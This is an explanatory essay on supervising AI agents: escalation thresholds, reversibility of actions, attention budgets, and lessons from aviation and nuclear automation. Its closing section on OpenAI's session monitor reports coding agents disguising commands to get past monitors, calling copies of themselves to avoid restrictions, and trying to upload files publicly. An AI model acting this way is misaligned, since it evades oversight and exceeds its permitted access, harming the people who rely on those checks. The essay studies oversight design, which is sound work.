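How long a supervisor can wait depends on what happens if the agent doesn't recover. Suppose that in 100 cases an agent has typed a figure into the wrong cell of a spreadsheet, which it can clear at any time. In ReInBench, the computer-use agents fixed at least a quarter of their errors within two steps. At that rate, a supervisor that waits two steps avoids about 25 needless corrections. In each of the other 75 cases the agent wastes two steps, which makes 150 in total, or six for each correction avoided. If a step takes ten seconds, that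 is about a minute. A needless correction can easily be worse than a minute's delay, since it uses a second model's time and may derail a run that was going well.

Now suppose that in 100 cases the agent's next action will delete the wrong branches from the team's server, and nobody has a copy. Even if 25 of the agents notice in time, the other 75 each destroy work that takes, say, an hour to redo. Waiting then loses three hours of work for each correction avoided, far more than a needless correction is likely to waste. The estimate of 25 is also too high, because agents typically notice an error about one step after making it, when the branches are already gone.

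Suppose the agent recovers during the wait with probability *q*, and waiting does harm *L* if it doesn't recover. Waiting is then better than correcting immediately only when a needless correction would do more harm than *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*. This assumes that the correction would work equally well before and after the wait, apart from the harm *L*. Better predictions of self-recovery help the supervisor tell errors with a high *q* from those with a low *q*, but when *L* is very large, even a good chance of recovery doesn't justify waiting.

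The supervisor can wait to decide after an error appears. For example, an agent might put a colleague's branch on its list of branches to delete. The list is harmless, and the agent may well check it again. The supervisor can let the agent keep working until it asks to run the delete command, then hold that command.

Waiting for the agent to correct itself requires knowing which actions are reversible, which isn't always obvious from the action itself. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or user must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If the branches are backed up, waiting could therefore do little harm even if the agent deletes them, provided that the program confirms the backup before it runs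 the command. An email that a client has already read fails the third condition, so a backup can't undo it.

A reversible change can also become irreversible while the supervisor waits. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else made after the agent's change. Their draft ratings of 536 agent tools class 62% as read-only and 21% as irreversible, but these ratings are partly a matter of judgement. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than the draft had.

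Agents are seldom equipped to repair their effects on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always remove a mistaken step from the text an agent works from, but can only partly reverse what the agent has done to the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was uncommon in general and that the ability to undo a completed payment or deletion was even rarer.

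## When is a decision worth a person's time?

A supervisor that holds a delete command for checking still has to choose who checks it. Asking the programmer takes a few minutes of her time and breaks her concentration, but the team may lose its branches if she isn't asked. Decision theory offers a way to weigh the interruption against the possible loss, and researchers were applying it to software assistants long before language models.

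### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment for her, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected value. If *p* is that probability, an option's expected value is *p* times its value if she wants to schedule something, plus (1 − *p*) times its value if she doesn't.

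For the branch deletion, the values might look like this. The numbers are invented, with 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst:

| | She wants the branches deleted | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1 |

Deleting is then worth *p* on average, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.4*p*, and asking is worth 0.95 either way. The agent should do nothing if *p* is below 0.125, delete if it is above 0.95, and ask in between. If the programmer is deep in other work, an interruption disrupts her more. If that lowers the value of asking to 0.85, the agent should ask only when *p* is between 0.375 and 0.85.

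Horvitz also looked for ways to make questions less of a burden on users. He timed how long users read a message before opening the calendar, found that they spent more time on longer messages, and had LookOut delay its offer accordingly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user. A coding agent could similarly wait until the programmer pauses, then show her a list of the branches it is unsure about.

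### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider a simpler choice, in which an agent has made a decision and must either carry it out or pass it to a person. Let *p* now be the probability that the decision is right, *c_w* the cost of a wrong action, and *c_l* the cost of the person's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*)·*c_w* on average. Asking costs *c_l*, and in this model the person always gives the right answer. So the agent should ask when *c_l* is less than (1 − *p*)·*c_w*, which means when

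*p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*

Suppose the programmer needs five minutes to check the branches, and the team would need 500 minutes to redo the work in them. The threshold is 1 − 5/500, or 0.99, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. If redoing the work would take only 20 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.75.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p*, its chance of being right, is accurate. An agent that overestimates *p* by 0.05 stops asking once its true chance of being right reaches 0.94. At that point, acting without asking loses an average of 30 minutes, six times as much as asking.

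DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured where eight language models set this threshold when nobody tells them the costs. The models predicted decisions from four datasets, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt included a statistic indicating how reliable a prediction would be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with similar credit scores. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

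A model's threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen family, the larger model had the higher threshold, at 81% against 56%. Two models had thresholds above 100%, so the fitted trend implies that they would escalate most decisions even when certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the right one depends on the costs. But a company that switched models could find its staff answering far more or far fewer questions, even if it changed nothing else.

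The researchers then removed the statistic and estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence was about 80% on average, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. This method assumes that a model's own confidence affects its escalation rate in the same way as a printed statistic.

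Telling the models the costs helped some of them. In one test, the prompt stated that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the right choice between acting and asking:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
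| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation worked better still. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on a dataset left out of the training. However, the prompt stated the model's accuracy. Without that statistic, the model usually made up a figure between 75% and 85%, and when the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for asking a question, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. So the models can learn the arithmetic easily, but a request to delete branches doesn't come with a statistic on how often such deletions are right. The strongest models of late 2026 may judge their own accuracy better than those tested here.

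### When the person also makes mistakes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume a perfect reviewer. The rule is easy to extend to a fallible one, although the extension and the figures below are an illustration and don't come from their paper. Let *h* be the person's catch rate for the agent's errors. Asking now costs *c_l* plus the errors she misses, (1 − *p*)·(1 − *h*)·*c_w*. This is less than the cost of acting when

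*p* < 1 − *c_l*/(*h*·*c_w*)

With the same values of 5 and 500 minutes, the threshold is 0.99 for a perfect reviewer. It falls to about 0.93 if *h* is 0.136, as it was for the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

An agent should ask a careless reviewer less often because her answers are less useful, even though her carelessness doesn't make the agent any safer. If the agent is 95% likely to be right, acting without review loses an average of 25 minutes. Asking the careless reviewer takes five minutes and prevents only 3.4 minutes of that loss. Both options are poor, but under the rule the agent acts without review because that loses less time on average.

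A designer should therefore compare the person with an automatic reviewer as well as with no review. For dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, the program is a better sole reviewer than a typical person, whatever the value of *p*. The person could still check what the program allows, but the testers caught only 5.2% of the harmful commands it missed. With that *h*, the threshold is 0.81, so a person's second look is worth five minutes only if an action has more than a 19% chance of being wrong even after the program has allowed it. If the program blocks 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, such an action must have had about a two in three chance of being harmful before the program checked it, and nobody would keep using an agent that often proposed such actions.

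The answer changes if the possible error concerns what the user meant. A program that checks only the conversation can't detect that one of the branches belongs to a colleague on leave, so it would catch almost none of these errors. Suppose the programmer would catch 80% of them. The threshold is then 0.9875, so a doubt of just over 1% justifies asking her. The question may therefore be worth five minutes of her time if it is specific, such as "Do you want these 23 branches removed from the team's server?", rather than a generic "Allow this command?"

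### What waiting for an answer costs

An agent that asks a person a question may have to wait for an answer, and so may other people. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe learned this from a system that they and their colleagues used at the University of Southern California from June to December 2000, described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each of about ten researchers had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks.

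The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday make the decision itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user hadn't answered in time. Another user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

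Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a calculation. The value of a decision is its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting for it. An agent can plan a sequence of steps, such as asking, postponing, asking again and then deciding alone. They estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding alone scored 14.8 on their scale. Asking first, and deciding alone if no answer came, scored 41.9. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was no better than deciding alone, because a reply was unlikely to arrive before the delay did too much harm.

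In this model, an agent waiting for a person to decide should make the decision itself when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement. If every extra minute does the same harm and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to start waiting is right to continue, and a time limit only forces it into a worse decision. A limit makes sense when each extra minute does more harm than the last, as when a room is filling with people.

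The agent can also delay the decision. Friday could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, which annoyed people but gave the user longer to answer. It learned to prefer one long postponement to many short ones. A coding agent can often wait with less disruption, by leaving the branches in place and working on something else until the programmer replies.

The new version never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. Over the seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users they made at least half of the postponements on their own. However, the researchers were testing the system on themselves and had no comparison group. Some of them began arriving early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late and move the meeting.

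The escalation rule adds any loss from waiting to *c_l*. Suppose the branch deletion is holding up a release, and the team would lose 45 minutes of work waiting for the programmer's answer. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.90. If the agent can do other useful work in the meantime, the threshold stays near 0.99. Some harms grow too fast for any person to answer in time.

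Scerri and colleagues also found that higher stakes don't always lead to more questions. When they raised the penalty for keeping coworkers waiting, Friday at first asked more often, because its own mistakes had become more serious. As the penalty kept rising, it asked less often, because waiting for a reply had become too harmful.

### Taking control back and returning it

So far we have considered who should make a single decision, but an agent that has just made one mistake may be more likely to make another. If it misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file, the results of that edit can mislead it again.

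Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe this with a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The rate of errors at any moment is a baseline plus a contribution from each past error, which fades with time:

error rate now = baseline + sum of the fading effects of past errors

The researchers tested the idea on records of 163 sessions by coding agents and 950 runs in which agents pursued goals that conflicted with rules. In both sets, a model that used past errors predicted later ones better than a model that used only the context. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. The result doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because some tasks may be harder than others in ways that the context didn't capture.

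If errors do cluster, the supervisor should tighten control after an error and relax it later. Suppose the programmer catches half of the agent's errors and the costs are again 5 and 500 minutes, so asking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 2%. The agent normally errs on 1% of its actions. After a mistake the chance jumps to 4%, and the extra 3 points halve every ten steps. The agent should then ask about each action for the next 15 steps before going back to working alone.

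Yan, Roze and colleagues worked out a fuller policy in a simulation where either a person directs the project or the AI works alone. The person's time, checking, erratic results and each handover all lower the score, so scores closer to zero are better. A program learned by trial and error when to switch. When the AI was in charge at the start, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When a person was in charge at the start, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge throughout. Without a record of how recent the past errors were, the program did worse than a person who never handed over.

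The best amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. When past errors had half their standard effect, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time. This rose to 46% at the standard effect and 74% at one and a half times that. With a larger penalty for each handover, whoever started in charge stayed in charge longer, because switching was no longer worth the penalty.

These numbers come from a simulation, not real agents, and it assumed that checking stops errors from spreading and that the supervisor learns of each error at once. With real agents, a person may discover a wrong edit only after the agent has built on it for an hour. Yan, Roze and colleagues expect such delays to make steady supervision more valuable, because stepping in after an error is then often too late.

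### One person and ten agents

A programmer who runs several agents at once has to divide her attention among them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out. If a robot works well for a time *N* before it needs attention, and each round of attention takes a time *I*, then

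fan-out = (*I* + *N*)/*I*

An agent that works for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help has a fan-out of 30/3, or 10, so one person could in theory supervise ten such agents.

A person supervising ten agents would have no time for anything else, and in practice even ten is too many, because several agents can need help at once. In a standard queueing model, in which working and helping times vary at random around their averages, an agent waits about six minutes for help. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that each additional robot makes the others harder to handle, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If recalling the context adds a minute and a half to each round, fan-out (the number of agents one person can handle) falls to 7, and the average wait with ten agents rises to more than 15 minutes.

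Making agents more independent doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that could work alone for a long time, but only after its user had written her instructions in formal logic. The extra time this took could cancel the benefit. A robot can also go longer without attention just by moving more slowly.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common versions of the estimate overstate fan-out. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. If the programmer doesn't trust her agents and checks on them after 12 minutes instead of 27, her fan-out is 5, however capable they are. Trusting them for too long also wastes capacity, because stuck agents wait for her to notice.

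Her attention is therefore a budget, and the escalation rule needs an adjustment. It treats a question as worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes, but with ten agents there may be more worthwhile questions than she can answer. Consider an invented hour:

| Request | Number | Chance it is wrong | Minutes lost if wrong | Share she catches | Minutes to answer | Minutes saved per minute spent |
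|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear what she wants | 4 | 40% | 60 | 90% | 3 | 7.2 |
| Deleting shared data | 2 | 10% | 500 | 60% | 5 | 6.0 |
| Changing live settings | 4 | 5% | 300 | 50% | 4 | 1.9 |
| Installing a new package | 10 | 2% | 200 | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Routine command | 40 | 0.5% | 100 | 14% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Answering all 60 requests would take 78 minutes. The packages and routine commands aren't worth asking about even if she has nothing else to do. The other three types are worth asking about and would take 38 minutes. If she can spare only 25 minutes, she should answer the unclear requests and the deletions, which takes 22 minutes and saves about 146 minutes. If she spent 25 minutes answering requests in the order they arrived, she would save only about 60 minutes.

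The questions about live settings lose out because her time has become more expensive. A minute of it must now save more than 1.9 minutes elsewhere. If λ is the number of minutes that a minute of her time must save, the agent should ask when

*p* < 1 − λ·*c_l*/(*h*·*c_w*)

If she supervised a single agent that sent a tenth as many requests, the worthwhile questions would take under four minutes an hour, and λ would stay at 1. As she supervises more agents, λ rises, and each agent must be more likely to be wrong before interrupting her is worthwhile. She can avoid some of this increase by combining questions, for instance by reviewing all four settings changes together.

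Unimportant questions also do more harm than the table suggests, because they tire her. Asking her about the 40 routine commands saves less than three minutes in total. If answering those questions makes her careless enough to catch 30% of the wrong deletions instead of 60%, she loses 30 minutes.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a robot-training method from a laboratory at Berkeley, lets the robot decide when to ask a person for help. The robot asks when its situation is unfamiliar or when it seems likely to fail, within a limit on how much of the person's attention it may use. The robot must therefore be able to detect when it needs help, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest language models often can't do.

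Setting a budget also doesn't settle what should happen when it runs out. If several agents go wrong on the same day, 25 minutes may not be enough to review even the deletions. Unanswered requests should then stay blocked, at least those for irreversible actions. Letting an agent go ahead because its supervisor is busy would repeat the mistake of the five-minute time limit.

### Predicting when people want to step in

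Instead of estimating costs, a program could learn from experience when people want a say. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, by Guo and colleagues, presents a dataset for this, CowCorpus, built from 400 recorded web tasks. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone, and the participants chose the rest.

A little human help can make a large difference to an agent's work. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) reported that in case studies using the same software on five websites, people and agents together completed 95% of tasks, with people performing only 15.2% of the steps. An agent that could predict those steps would rarely need to interrupt anyone.

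Even with training, the predictions are weak so far. Guo and colleagues tested models on 251 steps, of which people had intervened at 37. They left out the users who almost never intervened. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Predictor | Interventions predicted (of 37) | False alarms (of 214) | Steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Ask at every step | 37 | 214 | 15% |
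| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 55 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85% |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points over the untrained models, which did extremely badly. Before training, Gemma marked nearly every step as one where it should ask. After training, it classified no more steps correctly than a program that never asks.

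Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because it treats a needless question and a missed intervention as equally bad. The escalation rule allows a fairer comparison. Suppose each question counts as a loss of one unit, and asking at the right moment avoids the whole loss from a missed intervention. If a miss means a loss of less than two units, never asking is best. Between two and about six units, the trained Gemma is best, and between six and ten, Gemini is. Above about ten units, asking at every step leads to a smaller loss than relying on any of these models. The models are therefore useful for a shopping task, where a missed preference wastes a minute or two, but not for deleting a team's branches.

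Guo and colleagues also built the trained models into a working agent, which asked for help only when it expected the user to intervene. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those given to an earlier agent. Four of them had also used the earlier agent. The researchers didn't assign people to the two agents at random, and ratings don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

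People often fail to intervene when they should, for example when they respond to approval prompts, so a model that perfectly predicted their interventions would also reproduce these failures.

### What the calculation leaves out

The escalation rule requires someone to measure the harm of a mistake in the same units as a few minutes of a person's attention. That is reasonable for lost work, but much harder if the agent is drafting a condolence letter, choosing which job applicants to reject or deciding whose medical records to open. A mistake may also harm someone other than the person whose time is saved. An agent that handles complaints without asking saves its company's time, but its mistakes harm the customer. Adding the two together treats the company's saving as compensation for the customer's loss, although the customer never agreed to this.

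DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju included a fifth dataset of moral dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must choose whom to save. The six models they tested on it escalated between 68% and 100% of these decisions, whether or not the prompt included a statistic. Even the model that escalated least on most other tasks escalated the majority of these. This may reflect respect for human judgement, but the models' poor predictions of what people would choose were a sufficient reason to escalate.

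An agent may be 99.9% sure that its user would sign a contract and still lack the authority to sign it for her. Sometimes the user lacks the authority too. If a programmer isn't entitled to delete a colleague's branch, her agent should ask the colleague instead of her. Scerri and colleagues found that their users wanted some decisions settled in advance, regardless of which action the agent calculated was best. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Users could also require their agent to ask in particular situations, such as just before a meeting if it had already told the others whether the user was coming. The agent then looked for the best plan that obeyed these rules.

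Unfamiliar situations are also difficult because an estimate of *p* comes from similar cases in the past, and a new kind of task has none. When the trained Qwen model had no basis for an estimate, it still gave one, which was usually too optimistic. *ThriftyDAgger* avoids relying on such an estimate by treating unfamiliarity itself as a reason to ask. But the situation may be just as new to the person, and then her answer will be little better than the agent's guess unless she has time to investigate.

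## What if there is no time to ask a person?

An agent that has asked permission to delete some branches can wait hours for an answer. But if the command is already running, the programmer may lose most of the branches before she finishes reading the alert. She has just as little time if an agent is copying private files to a stranger's server or buying computing time in a loop. Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear reactors long before AI agents existed, and official records describe in detail how automatic action saved people in some cases and killed them in others.

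### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

A student pilot in a US Air Force F-16 fainted during a turn at more than eight times the normal force of gravity (8 g). In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how the student's instructor, flying another jet, repeatedly radioed him to recover. The instructor understood the danger but couldn't fly the student's plane. With less than four seconds left before impact, the F-16 rolled upright and climbed by itself.

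The software responsible is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. Twelve times a second, it calculates the path the plane would follow if the manoeuvre began now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain ahead. As long as the path clears the highest ground by a safety margin, the system does nothing.

The engineers had to decide how late the system should act. In flight tests in 1997, pilots triggered the same manoeuvre at lower and lower altitudes and rated how anxious each recovery made them. They considered the manoeuvre a nuisance if it started more than 1.5 seconds before it would have been too late, because they could still have avoided the ground themselves. The system therefore takes over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

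Auto GCAS has three design priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's flying, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, though it is the system's purpose, because people would switch off a system that might fly a healthy plane into a hillside or that kept spoiling low-level flights. The first priority means that the system sometimes has to do nothing. The FAA VAIL Project explains that it inhibits itself if it can't verify the readings that show which way up the plane is. The second priority led to a change after early tests, in which the system reacted to canyon walls beside the plane and kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted. The engineers made it scan a narrower strip of ground when a pilot was flying low on purpose, which reduced both false alarms and protection.

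According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilot sees converging chevrons and hears a warning before the system takes over, and can disable the system. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR quotes the engineer Mark Skoog on tests in which pilots could steer against the recovery manoeuvre. Overriding it for 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, so the test team locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder or cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

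Earlier systems for US fighters only gave warnings. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, decide and react, so it also goes off in many situations that the pilot already has under control. Skoog says in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that after one or two false warnings, pilots turned the system off or ignored it. A warning also can't help a pilot who has fainted. By 2006, despite better training and the new warnings, the rate at which US military fighters flew into the ground had not changed significantly in 40 years.

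Warnings seem to have worked better in airliners, which have two pilots and don't make 8-g turns. In 1974 the US required large airliners to have ground-proximity warnings. Accidents in which airliners flew into the ground then fell from about nine a year to about four.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Before that, the system had completed 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. The laboratory helped develop the system, and its count doesn't include needless activations. But there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would have crashed without it.

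### The first half hour of a reactor fault

Nuclear regulators give operators much longer than 1.5 seconds. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, so the plant should stay safe for that long without anyone touching the controls.

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that the half-hour figure rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. It isn't based on measurements of how fast they work. The half hour gives them time to diagnose the fault and plan their response. Many older plants offered less protection. NRC's *Item B-17* recounts that when the US regulator took up the question in 1978, some reactors needed operators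 to switch over the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe break, and they had less time to do it if the break was bigger.

Operators may start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to disable one that is responding correctly to a real demand. ONR accepts shorter response times where the task is simple. For example, a crane driver is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane, whatever goes wrong.

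A user who gets an alert about an AI agent is in a similar position to the operator. She may have been doing something else, and the agent may have taken two hundred steps since she last looked. Even if she can answer within ten seconds, her answer may be a guess.

### MCAS

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after takeoff, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. It was supposed to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and it relied on a single sensor to measure that angle.

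The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), reviewed the design before letting the plane fly again and found that a false reading from that one sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. When a pilot corrected this with the electric trim switch and then released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone.

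The pilots also lacked the information they needed to diagnose the problem. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS was missing from the aircraft manuals and pilot training, according to The Independent. A message that the plane's two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the crew of the first plane took longer.

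Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to fly the plane. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew responds. (The FAA had approved the original design, so it was partly reviewing its own mistake.)

A supervising program for agents could easily repeat this pattern. Suppose it wrongly classifies a settings file as corrupt and restores yesterday's copy, which removes a programmer's change. She puts the change back, and the program restores the old copy again. If it does this without notifying her, she may spend an hour looking for a fault in her own work. Limiting the program to one restoration and requiring it to notify her would probably prevent most of the harm.

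### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger plane and a Boeing cargo plane were on course to collide above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. When two planes carry it, their systems coordinate so that one crew goes up and the other goes down. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the sequence:

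| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide |

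The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Each crew followed its training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as most important, while the cargo airline told its pilots to follow TCAS even against the controller. The controller didn't know what TCAS had instructed. He was working alone at two screens ten feet apart, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was on their right when it was on their left. A controller in Germany saw the danger and tried to phone three times, but the phone system was down for maintenance. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) gave the late instruction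 and the Tupolev's descent as the immediate causes. It gave the contradictory rules and a management that had tolerated single-person night shifts for years as the underlying causes.

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Air Lines planes had nearly collided after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Revised international rules, in force from November 2003, stressed that pilots must follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it. This gave the machine priority only for the last half minute or so before a possible collision, and controllers remained responsible for keeping planes apart the rest of the time.

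### Do the same conditions hold for software agents?

These cases suggest that automatic action can be trusted when it has a narrow trigger, a known safe state to move to, its own reliable information, an easy override, and a settled rule about whose instruction takes priority. A few accidents and one success can't prove that each condition is essential, but software agents meet some of these conditions much less well than aircraft do.

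**The trigger.** Auto GCAS makes 43,200 checks per hour of flight. If it wrongly activated on 0.4% of them, the false-positive rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's reviewer, it would pull up needlessly about 170 times an hour. Consecutive checks aren't independent, so the true number would be lower, but no pilot would tolerate even a few. Auto GCAS can be so precise because it only has to predict whether the aircraft's path meets the ground. Some triggers for agents are nearly as clear, such as a spending limit or a command that deletes more than a thousand files. It is harder to tell whether the programmer wanted her branches deleted, because no instrument measures her intentions.

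The safe move depends on the machine. A fighter can nearly always climb, and a crane can stop, but a heavy transport plane may be unable to climb over a mountain that a fighter would clear easily, and may have to turn away instead. For an agent, the obvious safe move is to stop, but stopping halfway through a task can do harm. Suppose an agent is replacing a database password and has changed it on the server but not yet in the twelve programs that use it. If a supervisor stops the agent then, all twelve programs lose access.

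Blocking a single action can have the same effect. A reviewer might let an agent shut down an old web server, then block it from starting the replacement. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, but together they take the website offline. Undoing the first step isn't always safe, because Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring an old copy can erase other people's later work.

Programmers can create safe states where none exist. Many databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent can build and test the new server before touching the old one. It can also list in its plan where a supervisor could stop it without damage and how to undo a half-finished job. The supervisor then has to review the whole plan before the first step, because by the second step it may be too late to stop safely.

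If an agent wrongly identifies the server it is working on as a test server, a reviewer that reads only the agent's own record may repeat the error. Looking up the server's identity separately works like adding a second sensor. If the lookup and the agent's record disagree, the program should hold the command and ask a person, much as the revised MCAS no longer acts on one faulty reading. A second AI model is less useful as a reviewer if both models read the same misleading record.

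Anyone can stop a coding agent with one key, but it is less obvious how easy it should be to cancel the automatic reviewer's block on a command. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked. This is an argument for something like the rule for nuclear reactors, under which a person can always start a protective action but needs more than a click to cancel a correct one. However, a reactor's safety system responds to measured conditions, while an agent's reviewer is often wrong about what the user wants. A strict rule therefore makes most sense for a few actions that are dangerous whatever the user intended, such as publishing a company's passwords.

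Coding products already partly settle who has the final say, since Codex's reviewer can refuse even a retry that the user has approved. It is harder when two supervisors act on the same work without knowing about each other. For example, a program might roll back a faulty update while an engineer who noticed the same fault is installing a repair that works only if the update is still there. A priority rule would help only if each also learned at once what the other was doing, which the controller at Überlingen did not.

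### Reviewing a session after it ends

OpenAI uses a slower form of supervision for the coding agents its employees run. A model reads the full record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning, and the more serious cases go to a person within about 30 minutes of the session's end. The system covers 99.9% of this internal traffic. It has caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

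IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the system monitored tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or about seven a day. Many came from OpenAI's own tests, and no real session reached the highest severity level. With so few alerts, people can read each one properly. They also see the whole session, so they can notice when steps that each looked innocent form a harmful sequence. These are much better conditions for human judgement than an approval prompt offers.

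Nobody knows how many harmful sessions the monitor misses. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a well-hidden problem. OpenAI runs several monitoring models, including older ones, on each session so that they are less likely to all miss the same problems.

The main limitation is the delay. Suppose an agent uploads a file containing a password to a public website ten minutes into a two-hour session. The reviewer may not hear about it until 140 minutes after the upload. She can remove the file, change the password, check whether anyone has used it, and tighten the rules so the next agent can't do the same. But she can't retrieve copies that strangers have already made. If the agent deleted branches instead, colleagues may have spent those two hours working around the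 loss, even if a backup exists.

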